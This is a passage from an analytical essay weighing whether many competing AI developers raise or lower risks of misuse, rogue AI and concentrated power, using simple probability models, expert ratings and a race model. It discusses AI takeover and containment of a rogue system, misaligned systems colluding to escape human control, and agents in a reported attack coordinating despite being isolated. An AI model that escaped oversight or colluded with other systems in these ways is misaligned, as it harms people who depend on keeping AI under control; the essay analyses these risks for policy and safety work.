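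Competition can check a leader's power only if the returns to AI-driven research are modest enough for followers to respond. Progress can accelerate somewhat without ending this check if a follower can defend itself with AI a few months older than the leader's. Current lags between developers are weak evidence of whether followers will be able to respond, because humans still set the direction of most research.

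Competition can last only if development costs don't grow much faster than the earnings that pay for them, or if followers can copy the leader's work at a small fraction of the cost. DeepSeek is some evidence that followers can. However, a leader that expects to be copied has a reason to keep its best models private, which would prevent followers from training on their outputs.

Companies are independent of the state only if they can refuse an order and survive. This condition matters even if progress is slow and many companies can afford to compete. It is also the condition most visibly under strain, because Anthropic has already suffered consequences for refusing the Pentagon's terms, whereas research returns and costs could still move in either direction.

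## What many capable AI systems mean for misuse and rogue AI

If rivals survive a race, the world has several capable AI systems instead of one. Criminals then have more systems to try, and more developers could build a misaligned one by mistake. But people under attack also have more systems to defend themselves with, and other systems might stop a misaligned one.

### Why the weakest safeguard matters most

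More developers usually mean more misuse risk, because a criminal needs only one system that will help. Suppose each developer's safeguards have a probability $p$ of failing badly in a given year, and that these failures are independent. With $n$ developers, the probability that at least one set of safeguards fails is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 2 per cent, this comes to 2 per cent with one developer, 9.6 per cent with five and 18.3 per cent with ten. A catastrophe is less likely, because someone would still have to exploit the failure and succeed.

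Independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar methods to train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a trick that gets past one model may well get past others. If all developers' safeguards always failed together, the probability would stay at 2 per cent however many developers there were.

The formula also assumes that all developers are equally careful. If four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of failure and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one failure is 13.5 per cent. If the four careful developers made their safeguards perfect, it would fall only to 10 per cent, but if the careless one became as careful as the others, it would fall to 4.9 per cent.

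Real developers do differ this much. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, collected results from a set of safety tests run at Stanford. On HarmBench, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40. On another of the tests, all four scored at least 0.92, so how safe a developer looks can depend on the test.

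Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences remain. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI gave models tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

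Criminals with a choice of models will use the most capable one that complies with their requests. Once they have it, another careless developer adds little to the danger if its model is only equally capable, but a lot if its model is better. The number of developers therefore matters less for misuse than the capability of the best model criminals can use.

### The case for open-weight models

Open-weight models have the weakest safeguards because anyone who downloads one can remove them. But some prominent people think restricting open-weight models would be more dangerous than allowing them.

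Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail, or backfire by concentrating power. If only approved organisations may have the most powerful models, they gain a large advantage over everyone else. Howard wanted a balance between defending society and letting society defend itself.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be leading developers training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, because no other system could then check theirs.

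Meta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but open weights do offer a protection that competition among closed models can't. If a government ordered every AI company in the country to cut off an opposition party, the party could keep using a model it had already downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists related benefits: people can run open models without sending data back to the provider, and the provider can't change or withdraw them. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

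Muse Glimmer, the open model that Meta released with Zuckerberg's statement, can run on a personal computer, but it is much smaller than the leading models, so it is only a modest check on the companies that own them. Users also depend on developers of open models to keep releasing new ones. If they all stopped, the downloaded copies would keep working but fall further behind the leading models.

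### How far behind they are

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026. The gap doesn't seem to be closing, since Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

The UK and US governments tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

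The British tests gave a similar result. On 70 short tasks that each required a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models plan and carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks with no active defenders. In one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

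In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume the gap will keep narrowing. Closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April. CAISI described GLM-5.2 as still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

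Lower prices partly make up for the lag. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is less capable. The lower prices would help both newspapers and criminals.

A shorter lag between closed and open models makes open models a better check on power, because people outside the leading companies have AI closer to the best. It also gives defenders less time to prepare. While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, their developers can monitor users, ban some of them and repair safeguards. Suppose defenders can use a new closed model at once to find flaws in their systems, but need $T$ months to fix them. If an open model with the same capability appears sooner, after $L$ months, they are exposed for $T - L$ months. A hospital that takes nine months to fix its systems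 would be exposed for two months if the lag were seven months, and five months if it were four.

Developers could lengthen this window by holding back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks would help a company that can update its software overnight, but would help the hospital very little.

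Governments seem unlikely to extend the window much. The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious people.

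### Attack and defence

The case for spreading AI widely depends on attackers not having an advantage over defenders. Zuckerberg argues that one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had that ability, people would use it to repair their systems. He also expects the police and armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same model.

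Cybersecurity offers some evidence for this. Hugging Face defended itself in July with an open Chinese model because closed models restrict security work. A safeguard that can't distinguish attackers from defenders hinders both, and the attackers may have other tools. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told TechCrunch, in remarks reported by The Next Web, that ransomware criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

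A report that Epoch AI published in late October supports Papadatos. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. Software companies could respond by delivering fixes faster or publishing them later. In the long run defenders may well have the advantage, since a flaw needs to be fixed only once and companies can use AI to look for flaws before they release a product, though systems that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

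Biology looks worse for defenders. Even if AI designs a vaccine in an afternoon, the vaccine still needs trials and factories, while an attacker can choose when and where to strike. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely been a significant problem. He wants governments to control the physical materials, and says that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the first serious case could be catastrophic. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Someone can therefore consistently welcome open models that are good at hacking and still oppose releasing the weights of one that could help somebody make a pathogen.

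### Whether other AI systems could contain a rogue one

Each additional developer also adds a chance that somebody builds a misaligned system, even if competition doesn't lead anyone to test less. If one such system is enough for a catastrophe, the formula for safeguards applies here too, and more developers mean more danger. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that one misaligned system may not be enough. He sees three benefits in having many systems if none can quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage.

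1. Developers get repeated attempts at alignment. If the first very capable system turns out badly, they can learn from it and do better with the next.
2. Other systems can contain a rogue one. Societies survive the presence of criminals because most people aren't criminals and can restrain those who are.
3. Developers have less need to hurry, since one that comes a few months late loses some market share instead of everything.

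In support of the first benefit, Millidge points out that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had never seen a similar system. Developers instead spent years experimenting on weaker models and found methods that worked reasonably well.

All three benefits disappear if one system can pull far ahead of the others. Millidge leans weakly towards thinking this won't happen. Training a new model currently takes three to six months, so in a close race a leader would get through only a few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals had similar systems. A leader that could defeat any one rival might also lose to several acting together. He also argues that for somebody who expects a single dominant AI to be bad, it can make sense to race without any hope of winning, because a close follower leaves the winner less time to become dominant. This is an unusually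 direct defence of racing on safety grounds, but its weakness is that a developer that hurries to stay close may itself build the misaligned system.

Containment also depends on the offence-defence balance. As a rough model, let $x$ be the share of all AI capability that belongs to rogue systems, and suppose that one unit of attacking capability can overcome $a$ units of defence. The defenders win if $1 - x > ax$, that is, if

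$$x < \frac{1}{1 + a}.$$

When attack and defence are equally easy ($a = 1$), the defenders win as long as rogue systems have less than half of the total. If attack is four times as easy ($a = 4$), the limit falls to a fifth. If one of five equally capable developers' systems went rogue, it would have a fifth of the total, so the others could contain it only if $a$ were below 4. If two went rogue, $a$ would have to be below 1.5. For some weapons, $a$ might be so large that a rogue system with a thousandth of the total could do terrible damage, though doing damage is easier than taking control.

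The model assumes that all the other systems resist the rogue one in time. That would require their developers to detect it, agree that it is dangerous and allow their own systems to act against it. Millidge points out that many safety measures that stop a misaligned AI from harming people would also stop an aligned AI from disabling a misaligned one. For example, training a system never to attack a computer network makes it safer but less useful for stopping a rogue AI.

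Zuckerberg also relies on developers' systems to check one another, and he admits that self-improving AI could upset the balance. A system that found ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity could outweigh all the others combined, even if it ran on only a fraction of the world's computers. He suggests that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time, but adds that it isn't clear why the resulting systems would be benevolent.

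### Shared failures and cooperation between systems

Suppose each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five systems are misaligned is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000, and there would almost always be an aligned system to oppose the others. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a flaw in a method they all use makes every system misaligned, and that otherwise each system has an independent 11 per cent chance of being misaligned. Each developer still has about a 20 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, but the chance that all five do is now 10 per cent, roughly 300 times as high.

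Meanwhile, the chance that at least one fails has fallen from 67 to 50 per cent. Shared flaws are therefore less of a problem for misuse, where one failure is enough, than for containment, which depends on how many systems are left. Ten developers who all use the same methods offer much less protection against a rogue system than ten who use different ones.

Models from different developers are likely to share flaws. Developers train their models on much the same text from the internet and use similar techniques to make them helpful and harmless. Many also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation because open developers rely on it, but it could pass a leading model's flaws to the models trained on its outputs.

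The evidence so far is mixed. Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests, which shows that similar data and techniques don't produce identical behaviour. But refusals are the part of a model's behaviour that developers shape most deliberately, so these differences are weak evidence about hidden aims. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved in cybersecurity incidents. Broadly similar trouble at three companies within months suggests a common cause, but that cause could be how the companies set up their tests rather than anything in the models.

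Misaligned systems with different aims might also cooperate, since they could all gain by escaping human control and dividing the proceeds. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many OpenAI agents worked together even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Systems from competing developers would have less reason to trust each other than these agents did, so the attack is weak evidence about whether such systems would cooperate. It does show that developers can't assume their systems are unable to communicate.

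Millidge thinks a group of equally matched AI systems might eventually stop competing and divide resources according to their power. This would keep any one system from dominating, but humans would get a share only if they had power of their own or if some of the systems cared about them. Humans might have some power at the start, when two evenly matched systems would both want their support, but later they might have nothing to offer.

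Developers can make shared failures and collusion less likely by training systems in different ways and by using one company's model to check another's. But the same secrecy that hinders audits for secret loyalties also hinders thorough checks of this kind. Competition encourages both secrecy and imitation, so it doesn't reliably produce the variety needed for containment.

### Losing control without a rogue system

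Humans could also lose control even if no AI system rebels. In one story from his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes companies replacing their managers with AI because companies that do so outperform the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until nobody understands their network well enough to direct it. Profits keep rising, so shareholders and regulators are slow to object. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen.

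Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that leads to much the same result whoever takes part. If one company's board refuses to automate, a competitor wins its customers. Shutting down the worst company wouldn't help either, because another would take its place. The containment argument fails here because there is no particular system to contain.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the story still seems to require misaligned AI. Managers that really served their shareholders would warn them long before the oxygen ran out and help them negotiate rules with other companies. This is a strong reply to the story's ending, since shareholders would want to avoid suffocating, but it is less convincing about the earlier stages. People can know about a shared problem for decades without solving it, as with climate change, and every company that delays automation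 puts itself at a disadvantage for a benefit that everyone shares.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people could lose influence without such a dramatic ending, through steps that might each be legal and even popular. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies then find it easier to block laws that would protect people's incomes.

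People would still have votes and property, and aligned AI could help them understand what was happening and organise against it. Pensioners are a hopeful example, since most no longer work but still have a great deal of political influence. But they depend on a state run by people who expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems ran the state, the rights of people who contributed nothing would depend on how the systems were built and who could change them.

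Competition also adds to the pressure if AI-run companies that spend part of their resources on what people want grow more slowly than those that reinvest everything. If two such groups start out equal and grow by 9 and 10 per cent a year, the faster-growing group will be 1.2 times as large as the other after 20 years. If AI raises these rates to 90 and 100 per cent, it will be 2.8 times as large. At ordinary growth rates, people would have generations to notice and tax the difference.

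Zuckerberg describes a similar pressure on AI developers. He says that once systems can improve themselves, any developer that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive while keeping the large majority of it for people's own goals. But by his own reasoning, a company that gave self-improvement a larger share would gain on them, so that split would be hard to maintain without an agreement that binds every developer.

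Having only one AI developer wouldn't remove most of the danger of gradual disempowerment. The developer could sell the same system to thousands of competing companies and to rival governments, which would all still have reason to replace people. It could more easily slow the process down, for instance by refusing to sell systems that replace officials or soldiers, but if it chose not to, nobody else could stop it. Gradual disempowerment is therefore an argument for rules on how companies and governments use AI, and only a weak argument for reducing the number of companies that develop it.

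## How to weigh effects that point in opposite directions

More rival AI developers probably mean more risk of misalignment and misuse, but less concentration of power. Whether more rivals would be good depends on the size of these effects, not just on how many risks rise or fall, because one large reduction can outweigh two small increases. The count also depends on how people sort the risks. Dividing misuse into computer attacks and engineered diseases changes the count from two risks up and one down to three up and one down, without changing the risks themselves.

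Adding up the probabilities would be better, but it can still mislead because one catastrophe can rule out another. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, nobody can use AI to set up a dictatorship unless the AI is aligned well enough to carry out their plans. A lasting human dictatorship requires humans to keep control of the AI, so if the chance of an AI takeover is 60 per cent, the chance of such a dictatorship is at most 40 per cent.

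### A simple model of the loss

Let $m$ be the chance that misaligned AI takes over. Let $u$ be the chance of a misuse catastrophe if there is no AI takeover, and $c$ the chance that power becomes concentrated if neither of those things happens. Finally, let $w$ be how bad concentrated power is compared with an AI takeover. If $w$ is 0.5, it is half as bad, and if $w$ is above 1, it is worse. The expected loss is then

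$$\text{loss} = m + (1-m)u + (1-m)(1-u)cw.$$

The table gives invented numbers for a world with one leading AI project and a world with several.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover ($m$) | 8% | 12% |
| Misuse catastrophe ($u$) | 2% | 4% |
| Concentrated power ($c$) | 20% | 8% |

With these numbers, the loss is $0.098 + 0.180w$ for one project and $0.155 + 0.068w$ for several, so several projects are better if $w$ is above about 0.5. If concentrated power is as bad as an AI takeover ($w = 1$), the loss is 28 per cent with one project and 22 per cent with several, even though several projects are worse on two of the three risks. If it is a quarter as bad ($w = 0.25$), one project is better, with a loss of 14 per cent compared with 17 per cent for several.

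Suppose competition does more damage to safety, so that the chance of an AI takeover with several projects is 18 per cent instead of 12. The threshold rises to about 0.97, so only someone who thinks concentrated power is about as bad as an AI takeover would favour several projects.

When all the risks are fairly small, the threshold is roughly

$$w \approx \frac{\text{increase in } m + \text{increase in } u}{\text{decrease in } c}.$$

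The threshold is (4 + 2) / 12, or 0.5, in the first example and (10 + 2) / 12, or 1, in the second. So the answer depends mainly on how much each risk changes, and much less on its initial size. If having several projects reduced the chance of concentrated power to 14 per cent rather than 8, because one government could still command them all, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.50 to 0.92.

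The size of a risk matters when an AI takeover is very likely. If the chance of a takeover were 80 per cent with one project and 84 per cent with several, the increase would still be four percentage points, but the threshold would be about 1.6. Humans would rarely keep control of AI in either case, so rival projects could prevent few dictatorships.

In the formula, cutting misalignment risk $m$ by one percentage point reduces the loss by $(1-u)(1-cw)$ points, because some of the futures saved from an AI takeover end in a dictatorship. With one project and $w = 1$, that is 0.78 points. Better alignment would make things worse overall only if $cw$ were above 1. At a 20 per cent chance of concentrated power, that would require a dictatorship to be more than five times as bad as an AI takeover. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's conclusion that the conflict between the two dangers depends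 on circumstances and isn't inevitable.

Some of the model's simplifications favour having a single project. For example, it treats a misuse catastrophe as equal to an AI takeover, although most of humanity might survive an engineered pandemic and rebuild. If a misuse catastrophe were a tenth as bad as a takeover, the threshold in the first example would fall to 0.37.

Leaving out war has the opposite effect if the competing projects belong to rival states. Rendall and colleagues worry about war partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so two states might each believe they would win. If rivalry between states added a 2 per cent chance of a war as bad as an AI takeover, the threshold would rise from 0.50 to about 0.65.

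The terms are ordered to avoid counting the same future twice, and the order does not imply which event happens first. If a dictator seizes power with AI and loses it to the AI ten years later, that future belongs under $m$. Someone who plans a coup also has reason to weaken the safeguards that would reveal it, which makes an AI takeover more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

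### Human dictatorship or AI takeover

Most people who worry about AI would probably put $w$ below 1, since a human dictator at least has some human values. Davidson (2025) leans the other way in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He starts by comparing the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness they could get away with, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being honest, helpful and kind. Developers can also watch a system much more closely than any society can watch its members.

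An average AI or person would not take over the world. If an AI has done so, its training must have failed in some way. Davidson thinks the training may have given the AI fairly decent values and failed mainly to make it accept human control. A person who seizes absolute power is also likely to be worse than average, for instance unusually callous or manipulative. Some such people would take revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he considers less likely in an AI. But many bad rulers behave badly to stay in power, and one with nothing left to fear might become kinder.

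Davidson's main doubt is about future training, because developers will probably train AI systems more and more on tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as writing software. This rewards persistence and efficiency rather than kindness. An AI with such drives might use the future for something with almost no value to people.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction, because hardly any capable person wants everybody dead, while an AI with unintended goals might have no use for people. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, since past conquerors needed followers, and that a ruler who could replace people with AI might let very few of them live. A further reply was that extinction is final, while survivors could still hope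 for better times.

This last point seems the strongest reason for a low $w$. A dictatorship that ends after fifty years could be horrible without ruining humanity's long-term prospects. Even a ruler nobody can remove might give up power, or leave it to somebody better.

Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be 80 per cent as bad as an AI takeover, but half of all dictatorships ended early enough to do little lasting damage. Then $w$ would be 0.4, and one project would be better in the first example. If AI helped dictators stay in power, so that only a tenth of dictatorships ended early, $w$ would be 0.72, and several projects would be better.

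One can't simply combine an average $m$ with an average $w$, because both depend on how hard alignment is. As another commenter pointed out, if alignment is hard, an AI takeover is more likely and the AI's values are likely to be worse. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, an AI takeover has a 2 per cent chance and would destroy 40 per cent of the future's value. If it is hard, the chance is 22 per cent and the takeover would destroy everything. Eleven out of twelve takeovers then happen when alignment is hard, so the average takeover destroys 95 per cent of the future's value, not the 70 per cent given by averaging 40 and 100. If a dictatorship destroys half of the future's value, $w$ is therefore about 0.53 (50/95), not 0.71 (50/70).

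Another comment supports a higher $w$. A small change in misalignment risk matters mostly when alignment barely fails or barely succeeds. A nearly aligned AI may keep some human values, so the extra takeovers that competition causes could be less bad than the average takeover.

The choice of $w$ also depends on what people value. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will probably choose a low $w$, since a dictator would be more likely to let them live. Someone who fears suffering most may choose a $w$ well above 1, because some people who might seize power would be willing to torture others. Both positions are defensible, so with a threshold of 0.50, reasonable people can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about competition.

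### What expert ratings can add

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers some evidence about the probabilities. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

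The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity of only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

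| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, as before | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

These experts rated misalignment and concentrated power about equally likely to cause a catastrophe, so they evidently think concentrated power matters too. When all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation, which put it second after weapons and cyberattacks.

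The experts rated the risks from competition and centralised power almost equally before precautions, but expected precautions to lower the competition rating by ten points and the centralised power rating by seven. One expert called centralised power perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it. The three-point difference is weak evidence, since partly different groups rated the two risks and may have had different precautions in mind.

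The ratings don't supply the probabilities the loss model needs, because the experts didn't estimate how likely each catastrophe would be with one project compared with several. They also didn't estimate the chance of concentrated power assuming no AI takeover happens. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits, so part of the 18 per cent may reflect extreme inequality rather than rule by a person or group.

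A bigger problem is that the study defines competitive dynamics only as a danger. Experts who thought competition also protects people from a dictator could not express this in their rating. And because competition causes harm through unsafe systems, adding its 17 per cent to the figure for misalignment counts some catastrophes twice.

The study doesn't help with $w$, because the top level of its scale includes "authoritarian lock-in", an "existential threat to humanity" and a $100 billion loss. An expert who considered one of these a thousand times worse than another would still have had to give them the same rating. The researchers acknowledge that lock-in might need to be grouped with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

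They also caution that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Disagreement was greatest about risks without a track record, including misalignment and centralised power. The last round took place before the AI security incidents of summer 2026 and the court fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, either of which could have changed some ratings.

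### Predicting whether countries will race

The loss model ranks outcomes, but it doesn't predict what governments will do. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a model for that purpose. Two countries each choose either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. One of them gets AGI first and receives $A$, and the other receives the smaller amount $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance of being first is $x$, which is less than a half. If either speeds up, both lose an amount, here called $K$, for the danger of misaligned AI, misuse or war.

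Speeding up alone increases a country's chance of being first from one half to $1 - x$, so it is worthwhile if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > K.$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 40 and $x$ is 0.3, so the gain from speeding up alone is 12. If $K$ is 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does. Both end up with 60, although they would have had 70 at the normal pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title. If $K$ is 15, a country that speeds up alone gets 67 instead of 70, so mutual restraint is stable.

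But mutual racing is stable too, because the shared loss is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. If its rival is racing, a country gets 43 by keeping to the normal pace and 55 by racing too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise that each country needs a way to verify that the other is holding back. They also note that the result could change if a second racing country added to the danger. In this example, restraint would be the better choice even against a racing rival if the second racer raised the shared loss by more than 12.

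In a version with many rounds, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability $p$, and the countries earn something in the meantime. Let $C$ be what each earns per round when both keep to the normal pace, and $F$ what a country earns if it alone speeds up. If the countries each commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big((0.5-x)(A-B) - K\big) < C - F.$$

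In the example with $K = 10$, the bracket is 2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as the normal pace earns at least 0.23 more per round, perhaps because customers pay more for reliable products. If the chance is 50 per cent, the normal pace has to earn more than 2 extra per round. So as long as speeding up is worth its risk, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

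The main weakness of the RAND model here is that it includes concentrated power only as an advantage for the winner, not as a harm in itself. A world where the winner gets 140 and the loser nothing has the same total as one where each gets 70, and the model leaves out coups inside the winning country. The model is most useful for predicting how fast countries will go, which one can then use to estimate $m$, $u$ and $c$. It can also help identify measures that reduce several risks together. If the loser received 55 instead of 40, the gain from speeding up alone would fall from 12 to 9, less than the shared cost of 10, so mutual restraint would become stable. The winner's advantage over the loser would also shrink.

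### The effect of one more rival

Comparing one project with several leaves out the numbers in between. The next table takes "several" in the first example to mean three, and adds invented risks for two and five projects. The last three columns show the expected loss for different values of $w$.

| Projects | $m$ | $u$ | $c$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 20% | 14.3% | 18.9% | 27.9% |
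| 2 | 10% | 3% | 12% | 15.3% | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 12% | 4% | 8% | 17.2% | 18.9% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 6% | 6% | 21.3% | 22.5% | 24.9% |

If $w$ is 0.5, two projects are best, and one and three are equally good. If $w$ is 1, three are best. The best number lies between the extremes because the second project reduces the chance of concentrated power by eight points and the fourth and fifth together reduce it by only two, while the other risks keep rising at about the same rate.

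Each additional AI project plausibly adds less benefit than the one before. In simulations for *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user consults between one and six AI providers whose interests differ from hers. In most cases, going from one provider to two improved her results significantly. The simulations tested how well AI serves a customer, not whether anyone can seize power, but a second independent project might similarly be the most valuable one for checking a government's AI systems or supplying its opponents.

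However, most of the harm from competition may come from the second project, as it does in *Racing to the precipice*. In that case, an intermediate number of projects can be worse than either one or many. Suppose that a second, hostile project raises $m$ from 8 to 16 per cent and lowers $c$ only from 20 to 16, while five projects bring $m$ to 18 and $c$ to 6. The second project then causes most of the rise in $m$, through racing, but little of the fall in $c$. With $u$ as in the table and $w = 1$, the loss is 27.9 per cent for one project, 31.6 for two and 27.5 for five.

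Real decisions are usually about whether to add or remove one competitor, so judging them by the total effect of competition can be misleading. Suppose a government can stop a fourth company from buying the chips it needs to catch up with three leading ones. If the company caught up, $m$ would rise from 12 to 13 per cent, $u$ would rise from 4 to 4.5 per cent, and $c$ would fall from 8 to 7 per cent. Letting it catch up would be better only if $w$ were above about 1.5. Someone who puts $w$ at 1 should therefore oppose the fourth company, even though they should prefer three companies to one.

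The same mistake is possible in the other direction. Even if competition causes a third of all misalignment risk, as in the first example, where $m$ rises from 8 to 12 per cent, it doesn't follow that merging the last two independent projects would make the world safer.

### Deciding with guessed numbers

These inputs are very uncertain, so one could object that they are all guesses and that the model merely makes an opinion look like a calculation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

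Even reasonable-looking ranges can leave the question open. If the invented numbers for one project stay the same, but $m$ with several projects could be anywhere from 10 to 18 per cent and $c$ anywhere from 4 to 16, the threshold for $w$ runs from about 0.26 to 2.1. Most people's view of $w$ probably falls inside that range, so the model doesn't settle the matter with these inputs.

People who refuse to guess $w$ still have to decide, and their decision implies a guess. A government that merges its AI projects acts as if $w$ were below the threshold, even if nobody has estimated it. A threshold is also easier to discuss than a precise estimate. Two people who put $w$ at 0.7 and 1.5 both prefer several projects in the first example, so they don't need to resolve their difference. If they put it at 0.3 and 0.7, they are on opposite sides of the threshold and know that this disagreement affects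 the decision.

Uncertainty about $w$ alone is easy to handle, because the loss rises in proportion to $w$ and only the average matters. But unlikely extremes can dominate that average. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that a dictatorship would be 0.3 times as bad as an AI takeover, but sees a 5 per cent chance that it would be ten times as bad. The average is 0.785, so several projects have the lower expected loss in the first example, even though this person thinks one project is probably better. That conclusion depends heavily on the least reliable guess, so it is reasonable to be wary of it.

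Another approach is to look for an option that is never far from the best. In the table, having two projects is at most 1 percentage point worse than the best choice at any of the three values of $w$. Having three can be 2.9 points worse, and having one can be 5.6 points worse. A government that can't agree on $w$ might therefore choose two, even if few of its advisers consider two ideal.

Some measures are good whatever $w$ is, because they reduce more than one risk. Suppose independent audits that check for misalignment and secret loyalties would lower $m$ and $c$ by two points each. In the first example, the loss would fall at every value of $w$, with one project or with several, and the threshold between the two would stay at about 0.50. People who disagree about the number of projects could therefore still agree on the audits.

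## One Western project or several

A government can most directly reduce competition for the sake of safety by centralising AI development, which means merging several projects into one, usually under its own control. The two effects of competition conflict most sharply here, because a merger would end the race between a country's own companies but also remove the companies best able to resist the merged project.

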